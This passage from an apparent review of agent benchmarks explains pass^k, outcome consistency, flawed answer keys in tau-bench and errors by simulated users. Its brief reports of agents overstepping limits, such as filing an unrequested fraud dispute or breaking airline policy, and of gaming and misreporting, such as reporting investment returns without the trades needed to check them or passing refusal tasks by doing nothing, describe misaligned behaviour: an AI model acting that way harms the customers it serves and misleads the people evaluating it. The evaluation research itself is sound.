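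The judge's verdicts on individual notes seem fairly reliable. Agreement with human raters, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect. These figures may be slightly too high because Chong and colleagues counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Agreement was lowest when GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the judge, at 0.71 on the airline tasks and 0.60 on ToolSandbox. Each comparison covered only 27 to 42 notes, so this might be chance, but it is a good reason to use a different model as the judge.

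Notes are especially useful for finding out why an agent fails. In one difficult airline task, GPT-4o-mini's progress was 60% in 10 of the 20 trials and 40% in another 7. Chong and colleagues read the trajectories and traced the problem to a single note, which required the agent to cancel a particular reservation. They also built a tool that finds and groups such errors automatically, and added the errors to the agents' instructions. This improved most scores on ToolSandbox, but the results on five hard airline tasks were mixed.

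## Pass^k: success on every one of k trials

Pass^k is the chance that an agent solves a task in all k independent trials, averaged over tasks. Unlike the success rate, it depends on whether the agent tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

Yao and colleagues introduced it with τ-bench as a counterpart to pass@k ("pass at k"), the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i in a single trial, and there are T tasks, then:

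pass^k = (p₁^k + p₂^k + … + p_T^k) / T

pass@k = 1 − [(1 − p₁)^k + (1 − p₂)^k + … + (1 − p_T)^k] / T

At k = 1, pass^k and pass@k both equal the success rate. As k grows, pass^k never rises and pass@k never falls.

### Why every trial has to succeed

Pass@k comes from code generation, where a program can run automatic tests on each attempt and keep one that passes. If nine attempts fail and the tenth passes, the failures waste only some computing time. A customer service agent can't work this way because its failed attempts affect real people. Yao and colleagues point out that such an agent gets only one chance to serve the user, and for the same reason they rule out methods in which an agent reflects on a failure and tries again.

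The one-chance argument is a good reason to reject pass@k, but it doesn't quite justify using pass^k. A customer who contacts an airline once cares about pass^1. The expected number of disappointed customers in a thousand also depends only on pass^1, regardless of how the failures are distributed.

Yao and colleagues give another reason, which seems stronger. A company may use one agent for millions of conversations, and it wants the same request to have the same result however the customer words it. The k trials then stand for k customers with the same problem, and pass^k is the chance that the agent serves all of them correctly. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases. The customers it turned down would have a legitimate complaint and perhaps a legal claim. Failures confined to the same kinds of request are also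 easier to manage, because the company can send those requests to its staff.

The choice between pass^1 and pass^k depends on who will use the result. Yao and colleagues use pass^1 as their main metric for comparing agents.

### Estimating pass^k from a limited number of trials

Researchers don't know an agent's true chance of solving a task, so they run n trials and count c successes. Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k gives a value that is too high on average. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success, so the true pass^2 is 0.25, and a researcher runs two trials. The estimate is 1 if both succeed, 0.25 if exactly one succeeds, and 0 if neither does. These outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50%, and 25%, so the average estimate is 0.375.

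Yao and colleagues avoid this by counting groups of trials. Let C(n,k) be the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Of these groups, C(c,k) contain only successes, so for one task:

estimate of pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Any group of k trials has probability p^k of containing only successes, so the expected share of groups with only successes is also p^k. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or right on average. In the 50% example, it is 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. The benchmark's score is the mean of these estimates over all tasks.

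In the texting task, only trials A and B pass an exact database comparison. The five trials form ten pairs, and only AB contains two successes, so pass^2 is 0.1. No group of three trials contains only successes, so pass^3 is 0. Three pairs (CD, CE and DE) contain no successes and the other seven contain at least one, so pass@2 is 0.7.

| Trials that count as successes | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass@2 |
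|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no failed action) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A, B (databases identical to the key) | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| A, B, E (similarity of exactly 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A, B, D, E (similarity above 0.55) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Counting E as a success triples pass^2, although the contact is still missing. Any error in scoring individual trials carries over into pass^k, which often magnifies it. If a scorer wrongly rejects one trial in ten at random, a perfect agent has a pass^1 of 0.9 but a pass^8 of only 0.43. Repeating trials doesn't correct errors in the agent's favour, since the do-nothing agent passes the same refusal tasks at every k.

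### Noise when n is close to k

An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If the number of trials n equals k, each task's estimate is either 1 or 0, so an agent that succeeds in three of four trials gets the same pass^4 estimate, 0, as one that never succeeds. If n is larger than k, the estimate can also take values between 0 and 1.

For example, an agent with an 80% chance of solving each of 50 tasks has a true pass^4 of 41%. The table shows the standard error in percentage points, which is roughly how far the estimate typically is from the true value.

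| Trials per task | Standard error of pass^1 | Standard error of pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

With four trials per task, a five-point difference in pass^4 between two such agents could easily be due to chance. It takes about 16 trials per task to measure pass^4 as precisely as pass^1 can be measured with four. These figures account only for random variation between trials, and the choice of the 50 tasks adds more uncertainty.

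Trials also cost money. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about $0.61 per retail trial ($0.38 for the GPT-4o agent and $0.23 for the simulated user). They describe their benchmark as trading quantity for quality, with a small number of carefully checked tasks that researchers run many times. This design suits pass^k, which they plot up to k = 32 for retail tasks. A benchmark with thousands of tasks and one trial of each can't estimate pass^k for k above 1.

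### Two agents with the same success rate

Two hypothetical agents each succeed in 60% of trials. The steady agent always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest. The variable agent has a 60% chance of solving each task.

| k | Steady agent, pass^k and pass@k | Variable agent, pass^k | Variable agent, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
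| 8 | 0.6 | 0.017 | 0.999 |

At k = 8, the steady agent's pass^k is about 36 times the variable agent's, but its pass@k is much lower. Both agents fail 40 customers in every 100. The steady agent is safer to deploy if the company can tell in advance which requests it will fail, but otherwise it loses most of that advantage. A developer might find the variable agent more promising, because it has shown it can solve every task.

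Real agents fall somewhere between these two. Pass^k can't be higher than pass^1, because succeeding k times includes succeeding once. It also can't be lower than (pass^1)^k, the value for the variable agent. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the curve x^k bends upwards, so the average of the tasks' kth powers is at least the kth power of their average. For k = 2, the difference has an exact meaning:

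pass^2 = (pass^1)² + variance of p across tasks

If an agent solves one task 90% of the time and another 30% of the time, its pass^1 is 0.6 and its pass^2 is (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45. If the tasks were equally hard and pass^1 were still 0.6, pass^2 would be 0.6² = 0.36. The difference of 0.09 equals the variance of the two tasks' success rates.

### GPT-4o's fall from 61% to 25%

In the best-known pass^k result, from 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that such agents are fragile when conversations vary.

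GPT-4o's pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, if all the tasks had been equally hard for it, and 61% if it had solved the same tasks in every trial. The reported value is far from both, so the tasks must have differed a lot in difficulty. For example, the value would fit if GPT-4o always solved 24% of the tasks and had a 49% chance on each of the others, though the real spread was probably smoother. Yao and colleagues also found a wide range of success rates when they ran the retail tasks repeatedly with GPT-4 Turbo.

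Their reading is right in that GPT-4o could have reliably solved no more than about a quarter of the tasks, since each task it always solved would contribute 1 to the average. But "25%" can sound worse than it is. The fall from pass^1 doesn't involve any failures beyond the 39% already in the success rate, and a larger k would have produced a larger fall from the same agent. A pass^8 figure is much easier to interpret next to pass^1.

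### Separating consistency from ability

Pass^k alone mixes how often an agent succeeds with how predictably it does so. An agent with a 90% chance of solving every task has a pass^8 of 0.43, and so does an agent that always solves the same 43% of tasks, but the first fails 10 customers in 100 and the second fails 57.

Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on ability. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Their protocol runs each task five times. If p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, then:

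outcome consistency = the average of (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks

The formula starts from the variance of a series of 1s and 0s, which is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task the agent solves half of the time therefore scores 0, and a task it always solves or always fails scores 1.

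For the texting trials, p̂ is 0.4 and outcome consistency is 0.04. If E counts as a success, p̂ rises to 0.6 and pass^2 triples, but outcome consistency is still 0.04.

The measure is closely related to pass^k. Expanding the square, and using the true chances instead of estimates, gives:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (pass^1 − pass^2)

The steady agent at 60% scores 1 and the variable agent scores 0.04. Readers can therefore calculate outcome consistency from published values of pass^1 and pass^2. The published version of outcome consistency is too high on average because it squares an estimate from a few runs. Yao and colleagues' estimator avoids this bias. For a task that an agent solves half of the time, the true value is 0, but the published version gives an average of 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

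### Did reliability really improve so little?

Rabanser and colleagues combine outcome consistency with other measures, such as how similar the agent's actions and costs are across runs, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how well it handles rephrased requests and faulty tools. They conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability, which were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

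The success rates and consistency scores below come from three Princeton HAL dashboard pages, *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*. HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, is the software that Rabanser and colleagues used for their tests. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each of 26 airline tasks, rather than five; 79.5%, for example, is 62 successes in 78 trials. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't, so the other two columns can be calculated from the scores.

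| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | 20.5% | 0.761 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 60.3% | 0.795 | 6 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 79.5% | 0.829 | 5 | 18 or 19 |

Claude 3 Haiku's consistency score comes mostly from tasks it failed in every run. At least 16 of the 26 tasks fit this description, and each earned full marks for consistency. GPT-5.5 had two fewer tasks with mixed results, so its consistency score is only slightly higher.

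Pass^3 gave very different results for the same runs, rising from 4–12% for Claude 3 Haiku to about 70% for GPT-5.5. Of the tasks that each model solved at least once, Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 30% in every trial, GPT-5.2 about two-thirds, and GPT-5.5 nearly 80%.

Both descriptions are correct. These agents improved very little if reliability means giving the same result each time, but enormously if it means that a customer can count on the agent to do the job. The second meaning seems closer to what people usually want from a customer service agent, so the claim of small gains is easy to misread, at least on τ-bench. However, this comparison covers three models on 26 tasks and doesn't include GAIA, where the evidence for a plateau is stronger.

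A score that ignores ability is still useful for diagnosis. A developer whose agent fails the same eight tasks every time has eight specific problems to fix. If the agent has mixed results on twenty tasks, the developer has to find out what varies between runs. But such a score isn't enough on its own for choosing an agent. Claude 3 Haiku failed four trials out of five, yet its overall reliability score was 0.70, compared with 0.89 for GPT-5.5.

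### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Two agents with equal success rates can differ in ways that matter. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that a company can identify and guard against, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. Some people object that measuring reliability separately is pointless because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, just as a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair. But they argue that current agents are far from always succeeding on realistic tasks, and probably will be for some time, because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks.

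The bounds on pass^k show how much room there is for such differences at each success rate:

| Success rate | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 60% |
| 80% | 17% | 80% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 95% | 66% | 95% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

A success rate of 80% gives almost no information about pass^8, but a rate of 99% nearly determines it. So the objection is weak for most of the benchmarks that researchers use today, but it gets stronger as agents improve and might already have some force on the easiest domains.

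The number of trials also matters. At k = 100, an agent with a 99% success rate could have a pass^k anywhere from 37% to 99%. A company that handles the same kind of request thousands of times a week may therefore care about differences in consistency that a benchmark with eight trials doesn't show.

Rabanser and colleagues also concede that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is a poor one. A customer service agent should normally give two customers with identical tickets the same answer, but some variation in how it reaches that answer may be useful, because an agent that can try several approaches might cope better with an unexpected obstacle.

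### Severity, wording and faulty tools

Pass^k doesn't show which tasks an agent fails or why, even when it is reported with pass^1. Researchers at Sierra had to read the trajectories to find this out for their banking tasks. *𝜏-knowledge* (2026) describes a common pattern in which many agents carried out the expected actions correctly and then did something the customer hadn't approved, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card. Stronger agents were better at stopping after the expected actions. They also kept searching the company's documents when the customer brought up something new, while the weakest agents searched once at the start.

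Pass^k also does not distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o to check airline trials for rule violations. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of trials, GPT-5.2 in 5% and GPT-5.5 in 6%. The last two differ by one trial out of 78. GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.2 at solving tasks repeatedly, but these results provide no evidence that it broke fewer rules.

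When the agents broke a rule, the average severity was between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. These figures are rough because the judge, GPT-4o, is an old model, and Im's experiments showed that a weak judge can easily miss a forbidden change. The steep fall since 2024 is probably still real, because it is so large and the judge was the same throughout.

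Repeated trials vary the customer's wording, but the simulated user's instructions stay the same, so a concise customer is concise in all k trials. To test a wider range of phrasing, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the way people often type, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences, and told the simulated user to keep that style. They then divided the success rate on the rewritten tasks by the original rate and capped the result at 1.

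On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku both scored 1, meaning rephrasing didn't lower their success rates. GPT-5.2 scored 0.872, which implies a fall from 60% to about 53%, but this is a difference of only around six trials and might be partly luck. Most recent models lost little accuracy to rephrasing on τ-bench, while several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's tools limit the damage from a misreading because only a few sequences of calls make sense. An agent that misreads a research question can run an entirely different search.

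*ReliabilityBench* (2026) builds these conditions into an extension of pass^k. It reports a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of repeats, ε reflects changes to the task and λ is the level of tool faults. The faults include timeouts, rate limits, incomplete responses and changes to the data format. An agent passes an altered task if it reaches an equivalent final state, whatever words it uses. The surface can show interactions that separate tests would miss. For example, an agent may handle rephrased requests and faulty tools well enough separately but fail when they occur together. Measuring the surface requires many more trials, since every combination of ε and λ needs its own set of repeats.

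### Current scores

The most informative recent figures are for τ³-bench's banking domain, because Sierra publishes both pass^1 and pass^4. An average task there requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard | Reported pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning (March 2026) | 25.5% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh reasoning (May 2026) | 37.4% | 2.0% | 20.6% |

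Pass^4 more than doubled while pass^1 rose by less than half. Pass^4 usually rises faster than pass^1 when an agent gets better at everything, so this alone isn't evidence of better consistency. Dividing pass^4 by pass^1 is more informative, because it gives the chance that, after a success, the agent would also succeed in three more trials of the same task. That chance rose from 36% to 55%. After the launch, Sierra standardized how agents search the documents, and it ran the later tests at maximum reasoning effort, so part of the improvement may come from the test setup.

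These scores predate the newest models. Barres (2026), one of the designers of τ²-bench, dates Sierra's update to May 13, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July.

Sierra reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% pass^1 on the older airline, retail and telecom domains, but doesn't give their pass^k for larger k. An agent with 80% pass^1 could have a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%. Scores are also hard to compare over time because Sierra corrected many of these tasks for τ³-bench.

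Some developers publish only the success rate. Aleph Alpha, a German company, reported one score per domain for its model Kolibri-1, according to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, a site that tracks benchmark results. The site itself ranks models by task success alone. Its two highest telecom scores are 95.3% and Kolibri-1's 94.7%. The bounds show how much the missing figure matters in each domain:

| Domain | Kolibri-1's pass^1 | Possible range of pass^4 |
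|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 94.7% | 80% to 95% |
| Airline | 76.7% | 35% to 77% |
| Retail | 69.9% | 24% to 70% |
| τ³-bench banking | 38.1% | 2% to 38% |

A buyer can be fairly confident that repeated requests would go well on telecom, but on retail the same kind of score could come from either an agent that handles 70% of requests perfectly or one that might fail any of them.

Kolibri-1's banking score is also 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.5's 37.4%. Aleph Alpha used its own testing software, so the two scores may not be comparable, and a difference this small would be well within the noise anyway. If the two agents really are equal at pass^1, pass^4 is the obvious metric to compare next.

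Sierra, which has an interest in its own benchmark's influence, wrote in an earlier post that Anthropic's model cards had begun to discuss pass^k, and credited the metric with turning researchers' attention to consistency. Most developers could publish pass^k with very little extra work, since anyone who runs each task four times to get a stable success rate already has the data for pass^2, pass^3 and pass^4.

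## Wrong answer keys and unreliable simulated users

Every metric so far relies on a correct answer key and a simulated user that follows its instructions, but keys are sometimes wrong and simulated users sometimes make mistakes. A wrong key affects the same task in every trial, whereas a simulated user's mistake may affect one trial and not the next. Both kinds of error make an agent look better or worse than it is, by an amount that depends on the metric.

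### Errors in τ-bench's answer keys

The best-documented errors are in τ-bench's airline tasks. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested their safeguard, which asks the customer to confirm each write action before the agent takes it, and found that flaws in τ-bench were lowering scores. They read every airline and retail task, checked the answer keys against the written policy, and published a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. Rabanser and colleagues report errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

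Some keys contain simple mistakes. In one, the ticket is booked for Aarav Sanchez, although the instructions name Raj Sanchez. Other keys contradict the policy. The airline may compensate a customer for a delay only after changing or cancelling the reservation, but one key includes a $150 certificate for a customer who wants neither a change nor a cancellation. Some tasks have several acceptable outcomes, but their keys allow only one. In one of these tasks, the customer could book with no bags or with three free ones, but only the booking with no bags matches the key.

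Vague instructions cause similar trouble. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked detail. For example, a customer with two credit cards asks to pay with "the credit card", but the answer key accepts only one of them.

Wrong answer keys affect some agents more than others. In the certificate task, an agent that follows the policy fails and one that breaks it passes, so correcting the keys can change which agent scores highest. The table shows success rates without the safeguard, averaged over three runs.

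| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 moves from last on the original airline tasks to first on those in τ-Bench Verified. Its original last place is weak evidence that it was worse, because there were only 50 tasks and the three agents scored within six points of each other. But GPT-5 gained 34 points while Qwen3 gained 9, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The corrected answer keys may not account for the whole gain, since τ-Bench Verified also has clearer instructions, so the simulated user has less to make up.

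Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped scores at about 70% on airline and 92% on retail. If a correct agent always failed all 24 flawed airline tasks, the cap would be 52%, so it must pass some of them, at least in some trials. One correction only removes flight searches and a calculation from the answer key, and neither affects the final database. The count of 24 is therefore a poor estimate of how many verdicts were wrong.

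### A second audit of the same tasks

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) audited the airline tasks without knowing about the earlier work. They searched the logs of 13 agents for tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, then used these tasks to write a rubric. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the rubric to failed trials, reading the transcript, the policy and the answer key to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

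A manual audit found problems in 25 tasks. Nine answer keys contradicted the policy, eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors, such as a cabin upgrade tool that changes only the price. The table compares this audit with the others.

| Auditor | Tasks flagged | Share of the 25 it found | Share of its flags among the 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues, by hand | 24 | 80% | 83% |
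| GPT-5 | 35 | 92% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 96% | 73% |

The two manual audits flagged almost the same number of tasks. Both flagged the same 20, but they disagreed about nine others. Two teams identified those 20 independently, which is strong evidence that at least 40% of the tasks had a real problem, but the exact number depends on how much ambiguity an auditor tolerates. The models look useful for drawing up a shortlist because they missed very little, though about a third of their flags were on tasks that the researchers considered sound.

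The models searched only for failed trials that should have passed. That search can reveal answer keys that reject good work, like the one that rejected Claude Opus 4.5's upgrade, but it can't reveal tests that are too easy, like the refusal tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

When Kirgis and colleagues left out the 25 flawed tasks, the agents' mean pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. We can work out what the flawed tasks had contributed:

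(50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) / 25 = 1.6%

Agents almost never solved a flawed task five times out of five, so half of the benchmark contributed scores near zero to the average. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original score understated the agents' ability by about half. That seems broadly right, although some of the flawed tasks may also have been hard, and a correct answer key would not necessarily have raised their scores to 40%.

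τ²-bench inherited the errors, according to Cuadron and colleagues, and Sierra's main corrections came only with τ³-bench in March 2026, 21 months after the original launch. For that release, Barres and colleagues revised airline, retail and telecom tasks to fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the scoring. They credit many of the changes to outside audits, especially Amazon's, and say that Anthropic contributed several. They don't give a total, but the documentation for EvalScope, a separate testing toolkit, gives a figure of more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks.

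### What flawed tasks do to reliability scores

Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 flawed tasks instead of correcting them, and compared results on all 50 tasks with those on the remaining 26. Success rates rose for every agent. Calibration, which measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, also clearly improved. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

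Much of this pattern follows from the formulas. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each sound task and always reports 80% confidence, but fails all 24 flawed tasks every time because their answer keys are wrong. Suppose also that rephrasing the requests lowers its success rate on sound tasks to 72%.

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 41.6% | 80% |
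| Calibration | 0.62 | 1 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.9 | 0.9 |

On the full set, the agent looks badly overconfident because its stated confidence is 80% but it appears to succeed 42% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues give this as the reason calibration improved so much. Robustness doesn't change because it compares two success rates, and the flawed tasks lower both by the same proportion.

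Removing flawed tasks that an agent always fails lowers its measured consistency, because constant failure counts as perfect consistency, as it did for Claude 3 Haiku. But ambiguous instructions can lead an agent to pass a flawed task in one trial and fail it in the next, and removing such tasks raises consistency. These opposing effects may be why Rabanser and colleagues found no reliable change.

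### How often simulated users make mistakes

Lu and colleagues annotated by hand 1,032 ToolSandbox trajectories in which GPT-4o was both the agent and the simulated user. When the simulated user was given only a goal, it invented information in 12.4% of trials and failed to follow its instructions in 6.2%. The fuller instructions they chose reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%.

Lu and colleagues then repeated the whole benchmark four times with each of three agents. The simulated user made errors in 8.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 7.8% with Claude-3-Opus and 8.1% with Gemini-1.5-Pro. They conclude that these errors shouldn't affect comparisons between agents. The similar rates are good evidence for that but don't guarantee it, because one agent might have time to recover from a mistake that ruins another agent's trial.

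Yao and colleagues attributed at most 4% of a sample of τ-bench failures to the simulated user. This figure isn't directly comparable with ToolSandbox's 8%, because Lu and colleagues counted user errors in all trials, including harmless errors in successful ones, while Yao and colleagues counted only failures that the user caused. GPT-4o failed about 39% of its retail trials, so if the 4% applied to those failures, the simulated user caused at most 1.6% of all retail trials to fail. Converting the 8% to a share of failures would require knowing how many of the errors changed a result.

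*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents that build investment strategies and backtest them, which means calculating how they would have performed on past data. The simulated investor has a detailed strategy in mind but reveals each part only if the agent raises it. Four coding agents and a model without tools each attempted ten tasks three times. None of the 150 sessions passed, so the choice of denominator does not affect the success rate.

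Two financial experts who had not helped build the benchmark reviewed 60 of those sessions. For each one, they identified where the first critical error came from:

| Source of the first critical error | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 53 | 88% |
| Simulated investor | 3 | 5% |
| Automatic evaluator | 4 | 7% |

In most of its critical errors, the investor ended the session while the agent was still working. Because there were only 60 sessions, the true share with critical errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 14%. Even without these errors, the agent might have failed later in the session.

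When no agent passes a task, the checks may be broken. Cao and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Code a memory and letting it learn from the evaluator's feedback. It passed all ten tasks after a median of 34.5 sessions per task, so the tasks are possible, though customers would not tolerate nearly that much practice.

The simulated investor was much less reliable at judging the agent's work than at playing a customer. It was satisfied in 35 of the 150 sessions, but programs found a serious fault in all 35. In 29 of those, the agent had not delivered the trades or prices needed to check the returns it reported. Scoring agents by investor satisfaction would have tied Gemini CLI with Codex, at 10 of 30 sessions each. A language-model judge would have accepted 8 of Codex's sessions and none of Gemini's.

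### Changing the simulated user

An experiment from October 2026 shows how replacing the simulated user can affect a comparison. Hwang and colleagues tested three ways of giving agents a memory of past trials:

- ToolNet shows the agent only the tools that came after its latest tool call in past successes.
- H-EPM leaves every tool available and suggests two likely next ones.
- Insight memory adds written advice for similar situations.

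The experiment used 207 ToolSandbox scenarios with GPT-4o as the simulated user. A repeat on two small models used GPT-4.1 as the simulated user instead. The scores are average similarities.

| Memory | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4o as user | Qwen3-8B, GPT-4.1 as user | Gemma 4 E4B, GPT-4o as user | Gemma 4 E4B, GPT-4.1 as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.588 | 0.575 |
| ToolNet | 0.507 | 0.483 | 0.547 | 0.573 |
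| H-EPM | 0.476 | 0.496 | 0.554 | 0.559 |
| Insight | 0.556 | 0.527 | 0.620 | 0.583 |

With Qwen3-8B, H-EPM scored below the agent without memory when GPT-4o played the user, and above it when GPT-4.1 did. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the reversal could be due to chance. The ToolNet result on Gemma is more worrying, because a researcher who used only GPT-4o would have reported that ToolNet harms this model. ToolNet did significantly worse than no memory with GPT-4o as the user (p = 0.004), but the gap almost disappeared with GPT-4.1 (p = 0.92).

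Hwang and colleagues also used the new simulated user to build the memories, so the change may be partly due to what the memories contained. Their main conclusion is better supported, since insight memory scored highest in all four columns. A ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same with a different simulated user than if it was tested with only one, and rerunning part of the benchmark with a second model in that role would check this with relatively little computation.

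### Real users make mistakes too

Yao and colleagues respond to concerns about the simulated user by arguing that real users also make mistakes, and agents have to cope with them. This is a good argument for keeping some of these errors in a benchmark. If a user asks to text "Danna" and the phone's contacts include only a Dana, a good agent can ask whether that is the right person.

It doesn't justify errors that no agent could notice. Suppose the instructions are to text Dana, but the simulated user asks the agent to text Diana, who is also in the contact list. An agent that texts Diana has done what the user asked but still fails, because the correct action in the answer key is a message to Dana. If a real user made this mistake, nobody would conclude that the agent was incompetent. The FinCosmos experts similarly separated harmless slips from errors that could make a correct agent fail.

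### Equal fault rates, different pass^k

Cuadron and colleagues' 92% cap on retail means that a perfect agent would fail about 8% of the tasks because of wrong keys. The simulated user makes errors in about 8% of ToolSandbox trials. The table compares the effects of these two faults on a perfect agent's scores, assuming that every wrong key fails all correct trials, every simulated-user error makes its trial fail, and simulated-user errors occur at random.

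| k | Wrong keys, pass^k | Wrong keys, pass@k | Random errors, pass^k | Random errors, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.994 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99996 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.51 | almost 1 |

Wrong answer keys make a perfect agent look like the steady agent in the earlier comparison, so it loses the same 8 points at every k. Random errors make it look like the variable agent, so its pass^8 falls to 0.92⁸, or about 0.51, while pass@k hides the errors almost completely.

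Wrong answer keys lower an imperfect agent's pass^k by the same proportion at every k, provided that the affected tasks are as hard for it as the others. Random errors that spoil 8% of trials multiply pass^k by 0.92^k. If these errors affect all agents equally, the ranking stays the same but the gaps shrink. Two agents with a true pass^8 of 0.60 and 0.40 would score about 0.31 and 0.21, which makes them harder to distinguish with a limited number of trials.

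The 0.51 is a worst case, because many simulated-user errors are harmless. If these errors make 1.6% of trials fail, as estimated from τ-bench's retail failures, a perfect agent would still have a pass^8 of about 0.88. The same estimate suggests that GPT-4o's retail pass^8 of 25% would have been about 28% without simulated-user errors, and about 31% if the answer keys had also been correct. These rough figures suggest that benchmark faults explain only a small part of GPT-4o's drop from a pass^1 of 61%.

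Some simulated-user errors are more like wrong answer keys, because running the task again doesn't help. In three of the airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues flagged, the simulated user strays from the intended conversation, for example by confusing the direction of a flight or cancelling instead of asking for a certificate. Researchers can discard and repeat a trial that the simulated user spoiled at random, but if ambiguous wording causes the same mistake in most trials, someone has to rewrite the task.

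### Errors in a list of milestones

A key made of milestones can go wrong in more ways than a target database, because it also specifies steps and their order. The table shows how four invented errors in the key affect the scoring of the texting trials. The last two columns show the similarity score and the share of milestones missed, which MMR averages.

| Error in the answer key | Trial | Final databases match? | Similarity | Share missed |
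|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's phone number is wrong | A | No | 0.5 | 50% |
| The contact search has to come after service is on | B | Yes | 0.75 | 25% |
| Trying to send without service is a minefield | B | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| The send call and the stored message are missing from the milestones | C | No | 1 | 0% |

The wrong phone number appears in both the target database and the milestones, so trial A fails the final-state comparison and loses credit for the send call and the stored message, although the agent did everything right. Trial A then has the same similarity and share of milestones missed as trial C has under the correct key, even though the agent in trial C never sent the message.

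The other three errors affect only the milestones, so the final-state comparison still gives the right result. An unnecessary ordering rule lowers B's score by a quarter because the agent looked up Dana before turning on service. A mistaken minefield reduces similarity to zero but does not affect MMR. Milestones missing from the answer key inflate both scores, giving C a perfect result.

An error in one milestone usually changes an agent's score less than a failed trial does, so similarity and MMR can reduce the effect of a wrong answer key on the agent's average. But partial credit also makes the error harder to find. Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that almost no agent solved, where a wrong phone number in the key would stand out. With partial credit, every capable agent would score 0.5 on that task, making it look like an ordinary hard task.

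## The same trials scored by different metrics

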